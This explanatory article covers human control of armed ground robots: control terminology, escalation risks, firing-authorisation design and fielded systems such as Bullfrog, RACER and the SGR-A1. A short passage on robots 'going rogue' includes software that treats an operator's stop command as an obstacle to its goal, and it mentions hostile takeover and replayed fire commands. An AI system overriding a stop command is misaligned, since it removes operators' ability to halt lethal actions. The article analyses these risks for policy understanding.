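# Human-in-the-loop control of armed ground robots and the risk of unintended escalation

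## What do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control mean?

An armed ground robot is a weapon station on land whose operator is not on board. Some are gun turrets on a border fence. Others are tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry a machine gun forward while the operator sits in a shelter some way behind. Because nobody stands at the gun, an army has to decide how to divide the work of shooting between a person and the machine.

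Under human-in-the-loop control, the weapon cannot fire until a person authorises the engagement. Under human-on-the-loop control, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under human-out-of-the-loop control, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no person able to intervene in time.

DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a US Army lawyer's critique of these terms, finds this vocabulary as early as 1965, in a review of artificial intelligence for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorts weapons into three categories, with a human in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop. DiNapoli uses the report's definitions.

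### One engagement, step by step

A tracked robot might patrol a border at night with a thermal camera, a machine gun and a radio link to an operator two kilometres back. Its sensors detect something warm moving among the trees. The operator or the software then has to classify it as a deer, a farmer or a soldier. The camera tracks it as it moves, and the gun aims, allowing for range and speed. The operator or the software then decides whether to attack this target now, under the orders in force. If the choice is to attack, the gun fires, and one of them assesses what the shot did and whether to fire again.

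Either a person or a machine can perform any of these steps, so a buyer or voter learns very little from the word "autonomous" alone. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a briefing for diplomats by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends asking about each task separately. It also distinguishes autonomy from intelligence. A mine is about as intelligent as a toaster, but it is more worrying because of the task it performs.

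The usual division of labour looks like this, though real robots mix the columns (a teleoperated vehicle may well have automatic tracking):

| Step | Teleoperation | Human-in-the-loop | Human-on-the-loop | Human-out-of-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, on the video feed | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify | Person | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine, person may check | Machine |
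| Track | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Aim | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless the person vetoes | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Machine, on the person's command | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person, before any further engagement | Machine, with the person watching | Machine; people learn the result later |

In teleoperation, a person drives the robot and aims and fires its weapon over a radio or cable link. This is human-in-the-loop control by definition, because the robot does nothing without the operator. But a teleoperator has usually found the target by looking for it, while the operator of a more automated robot may first see the target as a labeled box that software has drawn on a screen.

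Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, thinks this matters a great deal. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which is a party to the debate and no neutral referee. His scale has five levels:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve.
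4. A program selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects and attacks without a human.

The first three would count as having a "human in the loop" under most official uses of the term. Sharkey rejects the third as well, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. So people who agree on the definition of human-in-the-loop control can still disagree about whether it is good enough.

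### What happens if the person does nothing

The CNAS briefing describes a human-in-the-loop machine as one that stops and waits for a person to take a positive action, and a human-on-the-loop machine as one that carries on without waiting. So if the operator does nothing, an armed robot will fire in the on-the-loop mode but not in the in-the-loop mode.

In the patrol example, the operator can't tell from a thermal image whether the man is holding a rifle or a rake. A human-in-the-loop robot doesn't fire while the operator hesitates. With a human-on-the-loop robot, ten seconds of hesitation may use up the veto window, the time a supervisor has to stop the weapon before it fires, and the robot then fires as if the supervisor had consented. Sharkey objects to veto control on legal grounds because attacking by default unless somebody intervenes runs against the presumptions in the laws of war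 that protect civilians.

A robot may receive no message because its operator is undecided, asleep, wounded, or busy with another screen, or because the radio has failed. The robot cannot distinguish a broken link from an undecided human, so designers have to choose in advance what the weapon does on link loss, the interruption of the connection between operator and robot. An earlier text of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons required that a human-in-the-loop weapon on an uncrewed platform must not, when communications fail, pick out targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, a weapon that has lost its link but attacks only fixed targets that a human chose beforehand still counts as human-controlled in this sense, because the human made the choice before the link failed. Choosing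 targets in advance works for a bunker but much less well for a man walking along a fence.

Holding fire is not always safe, however. If the warm shape is an assault party, the soldiers behind the gun may die because it didn't fire. According to the CNAS briefing, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with a human-on-the-loop mode, mostly for use against rockets and missiles that arrive too fast and in too great a number for people to approve each interception. When nobody is attending to the weapon, the risk with human-in-the-loop control is that it won't fire when it should, while the risk with human-on-the-loop control is that it will fire when it shouldn't.

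Labels often don't make clear what a robot does when its operator doesn't respond, and "semi-autonomous" is the least clear. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a CNAS study of how such weapons fail, uses it for weapons that wait for approval. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, uses it for on-the-loop systems. Someone reading a brochure for a "semi-autonomous" robot therefore can't tell from that word whether the robot will act without approval.

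The meaning of "autonomous weapon" also varies. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. It expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so the Pentagon draws the line in the same place as the silence test. Human Rights Watch draws it elsewhere, counting on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" only where supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop.

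### How much is a veto worth?

If supervision can be so limited that it makes no difference, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop control may not be separate categories. *Warfare* describes the difference as generally one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can switch the gun on and off, but the entry doesn't count this as on-the-loop control, because the active gun selects and engages targets by itself and a human has little ability to monitor and react at the machine's speed.

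Scharre argues more generally that the damage a failing weapon can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it takes before a person can correct the failure. The weapon's rate of fire, range and onboard ammunition determine how much harm it can do in that time. He gives the everyday example of a self-driving car, where handing the wheel to an inattentive passenger at highway speed in dense traffic gives "merely the illusion of control".

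In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the patrol robot's video takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs three seconds to realise that the figure is a farmer, and the stop command takes another half-second to travel back, so a veto takes four seconds. If the robot announces its target ten seconds before firing, the operator has six seconds to spare. If it announces the target two seconds before firing, the gun shoots for two seconds before the command arrives, which is about twenty rounds at ten rounds a second. The operator can prevent the shooting only with the longer warning, although both robots can have the same stop button and the same line in the manual about human supervision.

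A veto is useful only if the operator is watching, understands what is going wrong, and has time to intervene. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* points out that distance adds to the risks created by speed, through network delay and missing information. The CNAS briefing notes that people supervising defensive systems on a ship or a base have physical access to them, and can disable the hardware if the software ignores a command. The operator of a robot two kilometres forward doesn't have that access.

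The argument has limits, because a difference of degree can still be large. In Scharre's car example, the brake adds real safety when the car is moving slowly and the driver is paying attention. Similarly, a veto that comes too late to stop the first burst of fire may still prevent the fifth. But the argument does show that readers can't judge how much control an operator has from the label "human-on-the-loop" alone. They also need to know the length of the veto window and have some evidence of how quickly operators actually react.

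Time pressure also weakens human-in-the-loop control, though differently. An operator who responds too slowly misses the shot, but it is worse if the operator hurries and approves the shot because the box on the screen is red. Scharre acknowledges in a footnote that his case for the human as a safeguard assumes the operator has enough information to make an informed decision, so that approval isn't merely a formality. *The End of the Loop* gives this weakness as a reason to drop the phrase "in the loop", since the phrase sets no minimum quality for what the human contributes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a study of human oversight in computing and law, similarly treats the phrase as covering many set-ups with different limits, some of which fail for reasons outside the human's control.

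DiNapoli also objects that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Similarly, an officer who authorises fire on "anything in that treeline until dawn" is in the loop for choosing the place and period, but the robot chooses whom to shoot. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, wrote in a November 2026 explainer on the UN talks that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. For a gun, the loop that matters is the single engagement, so a robot that chooses each target in the treeline is not under human-in-the-loop control, even if the officer considered the order carefully.

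### Escalation, and three ways to get it

Escalation happens when a conflict crosses a threshold of intensity or scope that matters to at least one side. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes three mechanisms.

Deliberate escalation, the familiar kind, happens when a side crosses the threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain by it. One of RAND's examples is Germany's use of gas to break the deadlock of the trenches. On the robot's border, a commander would escalate deliberately by ordering the gun to fire on the other side's patrol, expecting the patrol's army to respond.

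Inadvertent escalation happens when an actor intends an act but not its effect, usually because the act crosses a line that the actor did not see or thought unimportant. In late 1950, United Nations forces pushed into North Korea after considering and dismissing the chance that China would intervene, which it then did. Historians long thought the trigger was the approach to the Yalu River on the Chinese border, but RAND cites later research in Chinese records that puts Beijing's threshold at the 38th parallel, much further south. On a smaller scale, a robot could do exactly what its operator wishes and still cause inadvertent escalation if a commander sends it to a hill that his own army regards as no man's land but the neighbouring country regards as its territory.

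Accidental escalation follows from an event that no responsible commander intended, such as a mechanical failure or a shot at the wrong target. RAND's ground-level example is Lexington, Massachusetts, where somebody fired without an order from either commander on 19 April 1775. More than six years of war followed, though the study notes that the shot began the war without causing it. A robot could set off a similar escalation through a wiring fault, or because its software labels a neighbouring state's patrol as infiltrators and the operator agrees. RAND also counts acts by troops against their leaders' wishes as accidental, so the category includes an operator who fires on a private impulse, even though the operator meant to fire.

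Unintended escalation includes both inadvertent and accidental escalation, and one can lead to the other. In August 1940, for example, German bombers hit London by mistake, Britain raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

RAND's remedies depend on the type of escalation. Threats can deter deliberate escalation, but they don't help when an opponent doesn't know which actions the other side considers escalatory. That opponent needs information. Reliable equipment, clear rules and front-line training help prevent accidents. Firing authorisation, the operator's command without which a human-in-the-loop weapon cannot shoot, most obviously belongs with these accident-prevention measures.

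Escalation also covers more than the outbreak of war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that incidents can escalate a crisis but that truly inadvertent wars are rare. A stray burst of gunfire from a robot is more likely to worsen an existing confrontation than to start a war from nothing.

### "Going rogue", and the two claims

People use "going rogue" loosely, but the uses share a meaning close to what Scharre calls a loss of effective control. The robot acts against its operators' intentions. This can happen in four ways.

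- In a malfunction, a broken part or a software bug makes the robot move or fire when nobody wanted it to.
- In a misidentification, the robot works as built but treats the wrong person or object as a target.
- In a hostile takeover, an enemy breaks into the robot or feeds it false data and turns it to the enemy's purposes.
- In the pursuit of a goal by the robot's own software, the program works towards an objective in a way its operators did not intend, for instance by treating a stop command as an obstacle to clearing its sector.

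Official policy has long recognized the first three. The American directive of 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, listed human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found the same list in the 2023 revision. The fourth is more contested. *Warfare* has a category for machines with something like moral agency and says that none exist yet, but a program can pursue a badly specified goal without moral agency.

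When makers and users of armed ground robots say that a human makes the decision to fire, they usually mean to reassure people. The reassurance depends on two different claims, that a human decision prevents unintended escalation and that it stops a robot from going rogue.

The claims overlap, since a faulty gun that kills a soldier across the border has gone rogue and may also escalate the conflict. But either can fail without the other. The robot on the disputed hill caused trouble because it followed every command. A robot that shoots up its own side's empty truck has gone rogue without giving the neighbour any reason to respond. The escalation claim depends largely on what the operator and the commander know about the other side, and improving the gun will not help them learn where the neighbour thinks the border runs. The rogue claim depends on whether the firing authorisation still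 blocks the shot when the rest of the machine has failed, and on whether the person holding it can recognise the failure in time.

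## How is the human decision built into an armed robot?

An operator who authorises a shot from two kilometres away relies on a chain of parts to see the target and fire the gun. Sensors produce a picture, software searches it for targets, and a display shows the operator some of the result. The operator's command then travels over a radio or cable link to a circuit that works the trigger. A fault near the start of this chain misleads the operator about the target, while a fault near the end can fire the gun without authorisation or prevent it from firing when the operator has authorised a shot.

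### From the camera to the trigger

The US Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS) is a stabilised gun mount whose operator usually sits under armour just below it. Its sensors are a daytime video camera, a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder, according to DefenceTalk's *Remote lethality* (2014), an Army News Service interview with Robert Testa, who led the technical work on remote weapons at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey. His engineers also developed wireless kits for such mounts, using a remotely driven vehicle as a test bed.

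The operator sees only what these instruments record. A thermal camera registers heat, so the operator in the earlier example couldn't tell a rifle from a rake once both had cooled to the temperature of the night air.

On a plain remote mount, a person searches the video, but newer systems use recognition software to do this. DSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Ground Vehicles* (2023), a survey by a Pentagon information centre, lists uses of such vehicles that include scanning for threats, relaying images of targets and informing the decision to engage. Typically the software compares the video with patterns learned from labelled images, and gives each match a label and a score. It does not show matches on the screen if they score below a set threshold. A low threshold might make the patrol robot from the earlier example draw a box around every deer in the wood, and a high one might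 make it leave out a man lying behind a log.

By the time a box appears on the operator's screen, the software has already determined where to look, what counts as a target and how to label this one. It is probably tracking the target, and the gun may be pointing at it. The operator still has to decide whether to shoot what is in the box. A careful operator can reject a false detection but can't correct a missed one, because no box appears for it.

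The operator also sees the video late. Testa's team aimed for a delay of at most 250 milliseconds, roughly the point at which people notice that the aiming mark lags behind the joystick. In that time, a man walking at a normal pace moves nearly 40 centimetres, and a gun firing ten rounds a second shoots two or three. Tracking software can correct the aim for the delay, but it can't show the operator any sooner that the man has dropped his weapon.

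The operator next arms the gun, which makes it able to fire but does not fire it. Usually the operator turns a guarded switch that powers the firing circuit, and uses a separate control as the trigger. Loading a round is a separate step, and in 2014 CROWS could not load or clear its gun remotely. Testa's branch had built a prototype, the Advanced Remote Armament System, that could do both and could change ammunition in about six seconds. Remote clearing is safer as well as more convenient, because otherwise somebody has to walk up to a loaded gun to unload it.

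Pulling the trigger on the control unit sends a message to a computer on the robot, which should check that the message comes from the right operator, that it is new, and that the weapon is armed. Testa thought an enemy would find it very hard to decipher the messages well enough to take over a weapon, even without heavy encryption, though he said his branch did not work on encryption. His view isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who records a fire command may be able to replay it without deciphering it, unless the robot rejects old messages.

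For a machine gun, a careful designer also has the control unit repeat the firing command many times a second for as long as the operator holds the trigger. If it sent only one "start" and one "stop", losing the "stop" would leave the gun firing. But with repeated commands, a poor link interrupts the firing. Testa warned that repeated dropped messages could make a system lose functions or shut down, and that a soldier defending himself needs a weapon that doesn't keep stopping.

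The last part is the firing circuit. A current moves a solenoid or a small motor, which pulls the gun's trigger.

### A rule in software or a gap in the wire

Designers can prevent current from reaching the trigger without the operator's authorisation in two ways. One is a software rule that bars the computer from powering the firing circuit unless it holds a valid approval for the specific target. The other is a separate circuit that physically blocks the weapon, such as a switch in the solenoid's power line that stays open until an independent receiver picks up the operator's arming signal.

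The software rule costs little to add and can be precise. It can tie an approval to one tracked person, cancel it if the tracker loses him, and refuse it after a certain hour. But someone can remove the rule by changing a setting or installing an update, and a bug can disable it by accident. Testa said in 2014 that his engineers could "easily" make existing remote weapons aim and engage by themselves, but that military doctrine held them back, as did sensors and processors that gave little or no assurance about what the gun would engage. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so restraint now depends more on doctrine.

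*Compliance by Design II*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, argues that legal compliance now depends especially on software, including its interfaces and runtime safeguards, because the software determines whether anyone can show that a weapon behaves predictably. It cites the US Air Force, which has adopted a common framework that separates mission software from particular aircraft. Software for ground vehicles is also becoming less tied to particular vehicles. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has spent about five years on driving software under a programme called RACER, and reported in January 2026 that users can load it on any vehicle with suitable sensors. If armies also come to install the software that authorises fire separately, inspecting a vehicle will reveal little about who can make it shoot.

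Engineers can make a software rule harder to remove. They can program the robot to reject any update without a valid cryptographic signature, or store the rule on a chip that nobody can rewrite in the field. These measures help protect the rule from enemy hackers and from soldiers who want to bypass it, but they don't restrain whoever holds the signing key, which may be the manufacturer or the army itself.

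A separate circuit protects against software failures. If the patrol robot's program labels a farmer as a soldier and a bug makes it issue its own fire command, the gun still can't fire while the switch is open, because no current flows. This protection depends on how separate the circuit is from the software. The operator is two kilometres away, so a receiver on the robot has to hold the switch closed, and that receiver probably runs code too. If the arming signal and the fire command pass through the same radio and the same computer, the separate circuit adds little protection, because a single fault could both close the switch and issue the fire command.

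A switch also carries no information about the target. If the operator arms the gun for one man in the treeline and the software then swings it towards another, the switch stays closed and the gun stays armed. A block on the trigger also cannot prevent firing caused by a purely mechanical fault. For example, a worn part can make a machine gun keep firing after its trigger has returned, which soldiers call a runaway gun.

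An example with invented numbers shows why an army might still want both safeguards. Suppose the software wrongly allows a shot once in 1,000 dangerous situations, and so does the separate circuit. If their failures are independent, both allow it once in a million. A shared battery or programming error would destroy that independence, and the one-in-a-million figure would no longer hold. Each safeguard may also block shots that the operator wants. If each lets 99 per cent of wanted shots through, the two together let through about 98 per cent, so the soldiers behind the gun face roughly twice as many refusals as with one safeguard. Neither safeguard stops an operator from authorising the wrong shot.

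To find out which kind of protection a robot has, a buyer could ask whether a software change alone could make it fire without an operator. If so, its human-in-the-loop control is a software setting.

### Other limits, and what they cost

*Two-step arming* prevents accidental shots, because a knee against the trigger does nothing while the weapon is on safe. But the extra step takes a second or so during an attack, so a crew that expects one has a good reason to leave the weapon armed all night, which leaves only the trigger step.

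*Limited arcs of fire* keep the gun from pointing at friendly troops or across a border. On a fixed sentry gun, a metal stop can do this, and a software update cannot move it. On a vehicle, the stop turns with the hull, so a safe arc needs software that tracks the vehicle's position and heading. Limiting the arc leaves a dead zone that an enemy can find and use. It restricts where the barrel points but not where the bullets land, and a rifle-calibre machine-gun bullet can travel more than three kilometres.

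*Area and time limits* allow the weapon to work only inside a set area and until a set time. The robot must therefore know its position and the time, often from satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can jam or falsify. The limits can also allow fire that would hit a civilian or prevent fire that is needed, since a farmer may walk into the area before the time expires and an assault may come just after it.

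An *emergency stop* cuts power to the weapon, the motors or both. A stop command sent by radio fails if the radio link does. A red button on the hull works without a radio, but only for someone standing next to the robot, who could be an enemy soldier. The usual safeguard against a lost link is to send the robot a continuous "all is well" signal and have it stop when the signal ceases, but an enemy can then stop the robot by jamming the signal.

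*Event logs* help investigators work out whether the operator, the software or the gun was at fault after an incident, but they don't prevent it. To serve this purpose, they must record what the operator saw, including the labels and the delay, as well as the commands and the settings in force. After a shooting at a border, a good log might help convince the neighbouring state that it was an accident, but the army that owns the log would have to be willing to show it. An enemy that captures the robot may also get the data.

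The remaining choice is what the robot does on link loss. Testa summed up his branch's theory as a rule that the system stops whatever it is doing and starts nothing new. On a mobile robot, the designer has to answer for the gun and for the wheels separately, and every default has a cost:

- **Hold fire.** The gun can't shoot anyone without authorisation, but jamming becomes a cheap way to disarm it.
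- **Stop.** A stationary vehicle won't run anyone over or cross a border. It may also sit in the open, blocking a road, until someone destroys or collects it.
- **Return.** The vehicle retraces its path to the last place where the link worked. This may save it, or lead a watching drone straight back to the operator.
- **Continue.** The vehicle completes its route, which suits a supply run or a reconnaissance. The gun can do the same only against targets that a person chose in advance.

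Defaults can be combined, so a robot that can steer itself could hold fire but keep driving when it loses its radio link. Testa noted that a self-driving vehicle could go well beyond radio range, but nobody would then be in the loop for its weapon, which he understood US policy to forbid. In 2014, radio range therefore limited how far forward an armed robot could usefully go. Once self-driving works, that limit gives an army a lasting reason to relax the hold-fire default, particularly because jamming, hills and distance all break links in war.

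### Bullfrog

Bullfrog is a robotic mount that automatically aims an ordinary machine gun. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose it for a counter-drone system mounted on two light off-road vehicles. *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the Army and Navy already use it. *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* (Sengupta) reports sales to the South Korean and Emirati armed forces.

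The Marines' version carries an M240 machine gun and weighs about 136 kilograms without ammunition. Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni* describes Bullfrog's sensors as entirely passive. The system finds and follows targets with cameras and image processing, and emits no radar signal that could give away its position. According to TechSpot, the software detects, identifies and tracks a target, then presents it to an operator, who approves the shot. That puts Bullfrog at the third level of Sharkey's scale.

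So much of it is automated because drones approach quickly. The gun's effective range is 800 metres, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that in about 29 seconds. One operator can reasonably look at one drone in that time. If six arrive together, there are less than five seconds for each, including the time the gun needs to hit them. The gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, and the rounds that miss fall to the ground.

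The maker, Allen Control Systems, sells Bullfrog for use against drones, but TechSpot noted that the company's footage shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company then told The Register, a technology news site, that Bullfrog can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight. A representative said it has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets, including human combatants".

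This statement describes software and leaves open whether there is also a separate blocking circuit. A buyer would want to know who can change the protections and whether every customer gets the same ones. "Designated targets" is also vague. It might mean anything the software has marked, or only certain classes of target. If it means only certain classes, the gun might be free to engage drones by itself. The Defense Post describes autonomous and semi-autonomous modes with human authorisation required to fire. If both modes require it, they must differ in how the gun searches and aims. In its July announcement of the Marine Corps deal, Allen Control Systems advertised a weapon that can "detect, track, and defeat" threats and did not mention the operator's approval.

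Official language can be just as vague. At Fort Bragg in 2026, the Army tested a counter-drone turret with what Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) calls a "human-authorized effector". An effector is the part that does the damage. The phrase shows that a person authorises something, but not whether the approval covers one burst, one drone or the next ten minutes.

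TechSpot criticizes Bullfrog for reducing human oversight to a single decision, which an operator may make under pressure and based largely on what the software reports. It concludes that the weapon appears to meet the Pentagon's requirement of appropriate human judgment, but that the final button press means little when the software has selected, tracked and recommended the target. This goes a bit too far, because if the protections work, the gun still does not fire until the operator presses the button. But TechSpot is right that the button adds no information. An operator with no other view of the target can confirm little more than that the picture looks like a drone. That check may well be enough for a quadcopter heading straight at the vehicle, but it is much weaker for deciding whether a person in a field is a combatant. The footage of ground targets therefore matters more than the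 company's marketing suggests.

### The RACER trial at Fort Knox

On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four uncrewed vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in a mock hunt for enemy forces. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reports that US European Command asked for the trial to find out whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find the enemy without exposing soldiers.

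The exercise began with a simulated warning drawn from satellite images. The operator gave the four vehicles their mission, which requires little more than marking a grid over a passable corridor, and they then used their own sensors to assess the terrain. One drove ahead while the other three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target, stopped, and waited for orders. Two more vehicles came up to cover it, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 275 metres away. The last vehicle then moved forward as the leader crossed the top of the hill.

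Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes DARPA's post on the trial, in which the agency's Jason Gregory said that the robots moved and made detections autonomously, "but they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays the Army's own article, which reports that the operator received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. Gregory said there that the operator had full control over how to respond to what the robots saw.

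That fairly describes the arrangement and its limit, which is that the software determines what the robots see. Cropping saves bandwidth and attention, but it can cut out children standing ten metres from the vehicle, or a fence that shows which country the vehicle is in. An operator who can call up the full video, or send a drone for a second look, is in a much better position than one who gets only the crop. Three of the four vehicles carried drones, which the Army said could either observe or attack, so the means for a second look were available.

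Stopping to wait for orders was a cautious default, but the vehicles needed approval only to use their weapons. They chose their own routes across country, and on a real front a robot sent beyond the forward troops could alarm the other side well before anyone asked for permission to fire.

DARPA's *RACER* page describes the project's aim as software that drives off-road at least as fast as a human. RACER is not a fire-control project, and the weapons added at Fort Knox came from other parties. The Army's photo captions identify the drones as single-use attack craft from the defence company Anduril and the vehicles as Overland AI's. The two firms had held a joint demonstration in 2025, when Anduril (2025) warned that separate systems are not always designed to work together. An approval could get lost, arrive late or be applied to the wrong target wherever two companies' products connect.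 A technician at the trial said that soldiers could mount almost anything on the vehicles, including machine guns, and each new weapon would need its own firing circuit and its own test.

The trial, watched by about two dozen official visitors, showed that a team of vehicles can find a target, wait, and pass the decision to a person. It provides little evidence about the final steps before firing, since a simulated rocket doesn't test whether a real firing circuit stays open when it should. OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published figures for hits, misses or response times. DARPA planned another trial for December 2026 to collect soldiers' opinions. That trial could usefully record how many false detections the operators reject, and how long they look at each image before they approve it.

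## Who decides to fire on the armed ground robots in use today?

The Fort Knox trial used a simulated rocket, but several armies already use robots that carry live ammunition. Israel has guarded a border with remote gun turrets, two Gulf states reportedly protect air bases with them, and Ukraine has sent armed vehicles against Russian trenches since at least December 2024. In almost every published account, a person fires these weapons remotely. However, most of the accounts come from the weapons' makers and the military units that use them, and the accounts of one well-known turret contradict each other.

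### South Korea's SGR-A1

The demilitarized zone (DMZ) between North and South Korea is about 250 kilometres long and four kilometres wide, and South Korea needs many soldiers to watch it. According to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008), the government wanted to automate the job because it planned to cut its force of 680,000 by more than a quarter over twelve years.

Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's defence subsidiary, developed the SGR-A1 for this purpose. It is a fixed turret with cameras, heat and motion detectors and a light machine gun. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) puts the range of the sensors at about two miles by day and one by night, and the range of the gun at 800 metres. The turret can also give spoken warnings and recognise some gestures of surrender, such as raised hands.

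Everyone agrees that the SGR-A1 finds people by itself. The dispute is about whether it can also shoot them by itself.

Velez-Green, who worked at CNAS and favours such guns because he thinks they deter attack, collected the evidence for and against an automatic firing mode. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, several large news organisations and a report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research all described one. Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team, said in 2007 that a human "should" make the ultimate decision about shooting, which Velez-Green takes to imply that the robot could make it.

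Samsung denied this. In 2007 it told *Popular Science* that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Army Technology, citing a South Korean news agency's report on a guard-post trial, also described a robot that alerts a command centre and fires when ordered to.

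The evidence for an automatic mode is weaker than the number of reports suggests. An engineer who says a human "should" decide could be explaining why he built the gun without an automatic mode. The university's report deserves more weight, but Velez-Green doesn't mention anyone testing the gun, and news organisations often repeat one another. Samsung's account of the key isn't conclusive either, because it describes one way to fire the gun and there could be another.

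Human Rights Watch (2012) somewhat surprisingly supports Samsung's version. It captioned a photograph of the turret as a "precursor" that fires if a human grants the command, even though it was campaigning against autonomous weapons and would have gained from finding one already in use.

### Why an outsider can't settle it

To learn who decides to fire, an outsider would have to find out whether the gun has an automatic mode and, if so, whether the soldiers using it have switched that mode on. A photograph wouldn't help, because the turret looks the same in either mode. Watching the gun shoot wouldn't help much either, because an observer at the fence can't see whether somebody in the command centre pressed a button.

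If Samsung let journalists watch an operator turn the key and fire, that would show only that the gun can fire this way. To rule out any other way, an inspector would have to examine the firing circuit and the software, and do so repeatedly, because an army unit could change the settings the next day. The gun's logs might show who authorised each past shot, but the army holds the logs.

The denials are also hard to interpret. Velez-Green argues that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could admit to an automatic mode even if the gun had one. He cites Peter Asaro, a co-founder of Sharkey's committee, on the bad press South Korea got for having killer robots on its border. If Samsung would have denied the mode either way, its denial is very weak evidence. That argument probably goes a bit far, since a company that hopes to export a weapon has some reason to describe it accurately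 to future buyers. But Velez-Green seems right to conclude that outsiders can't be sure whether the gun has the mode.

Who decides to fire matters because the software is crude. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to identify any human in the DMZ as an enemy. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and can't tell a civilian from a soldier. Velez-Green argues that the DMZ has no civilians and that most refugees from the North leave through China. But some do not, and the software would not distinguish a soldier defecting across the zone at night from any other intruder if he were using his hands to climb a bank.

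According to SIPRI, the SGR-A1 can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes control, uses the turret's camera and loudspeaker to challenge the intruder, and decides whether to shoot after seeing how the intruder reacts. Each robot reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

A human operator usually has time to decide whether to fire. On open ground, someone walking at five kilometres an hour would take nearly half an hour by day, and about ten minutes at night, to get from the edge of the sensors' range to the edge of the gun's. Trees and hills shorten those times, but an army still has little reason to let the gun fire automatically at a lone intruder on foot. Velez-Green's case for automatic fire is based on snipers and on mass attacks that would overwhelm the operators.

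The SGR-A1 may no longer be in use, since SIPRI listed it as already retired in 2017. SIPRI also reports that South Korea never fielded the gun inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons there, and deployed it only experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2015, Velez-Green had mentioned reports of several working units. Some of the confusion may come from loose use of "in" and "along" the DMZ, since a guard post at the southern edge could be described either way. If SIPRI is right, the standard example of a killer robot on a border is out of service, and the dispute over its firing mode is now historical.

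### Super aEgis II and its buyers

DODAAM, another South Korean company, completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. It is a heavier gun, usually 12.7 millimetres in calibre, and DODAAM says it can detect a person at up to three kilometres by day and 2.2 kilometres by night.

Published descriptions of this turret also disagree. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes a robot that detects and fires at people autonomously, while StrategyPage (2011) describes human operators who control whether the turret can fire. Both descriptions can be accurate because the gun has several modes.

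According to SIPRI, DODAAM originally designed the turret to carry out the whole engagement by itself, including questioning and warning the target through a loudspeaker. Prospective users reportedly worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then revised it to offer human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. DODAAM has said all its users chose this mode.

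The gun's manufacturer offered full autonomy and its customers turned it down, although people often assume that military customers want more autonomy and others have to restrain them. Self-interest probably explains much of this. SIPRI reports that the gun protects air bases and other important sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The customers' own mechanics, guards and delivery drivers move around an air base, and a fully autonomous gun could shoot them by mistake.

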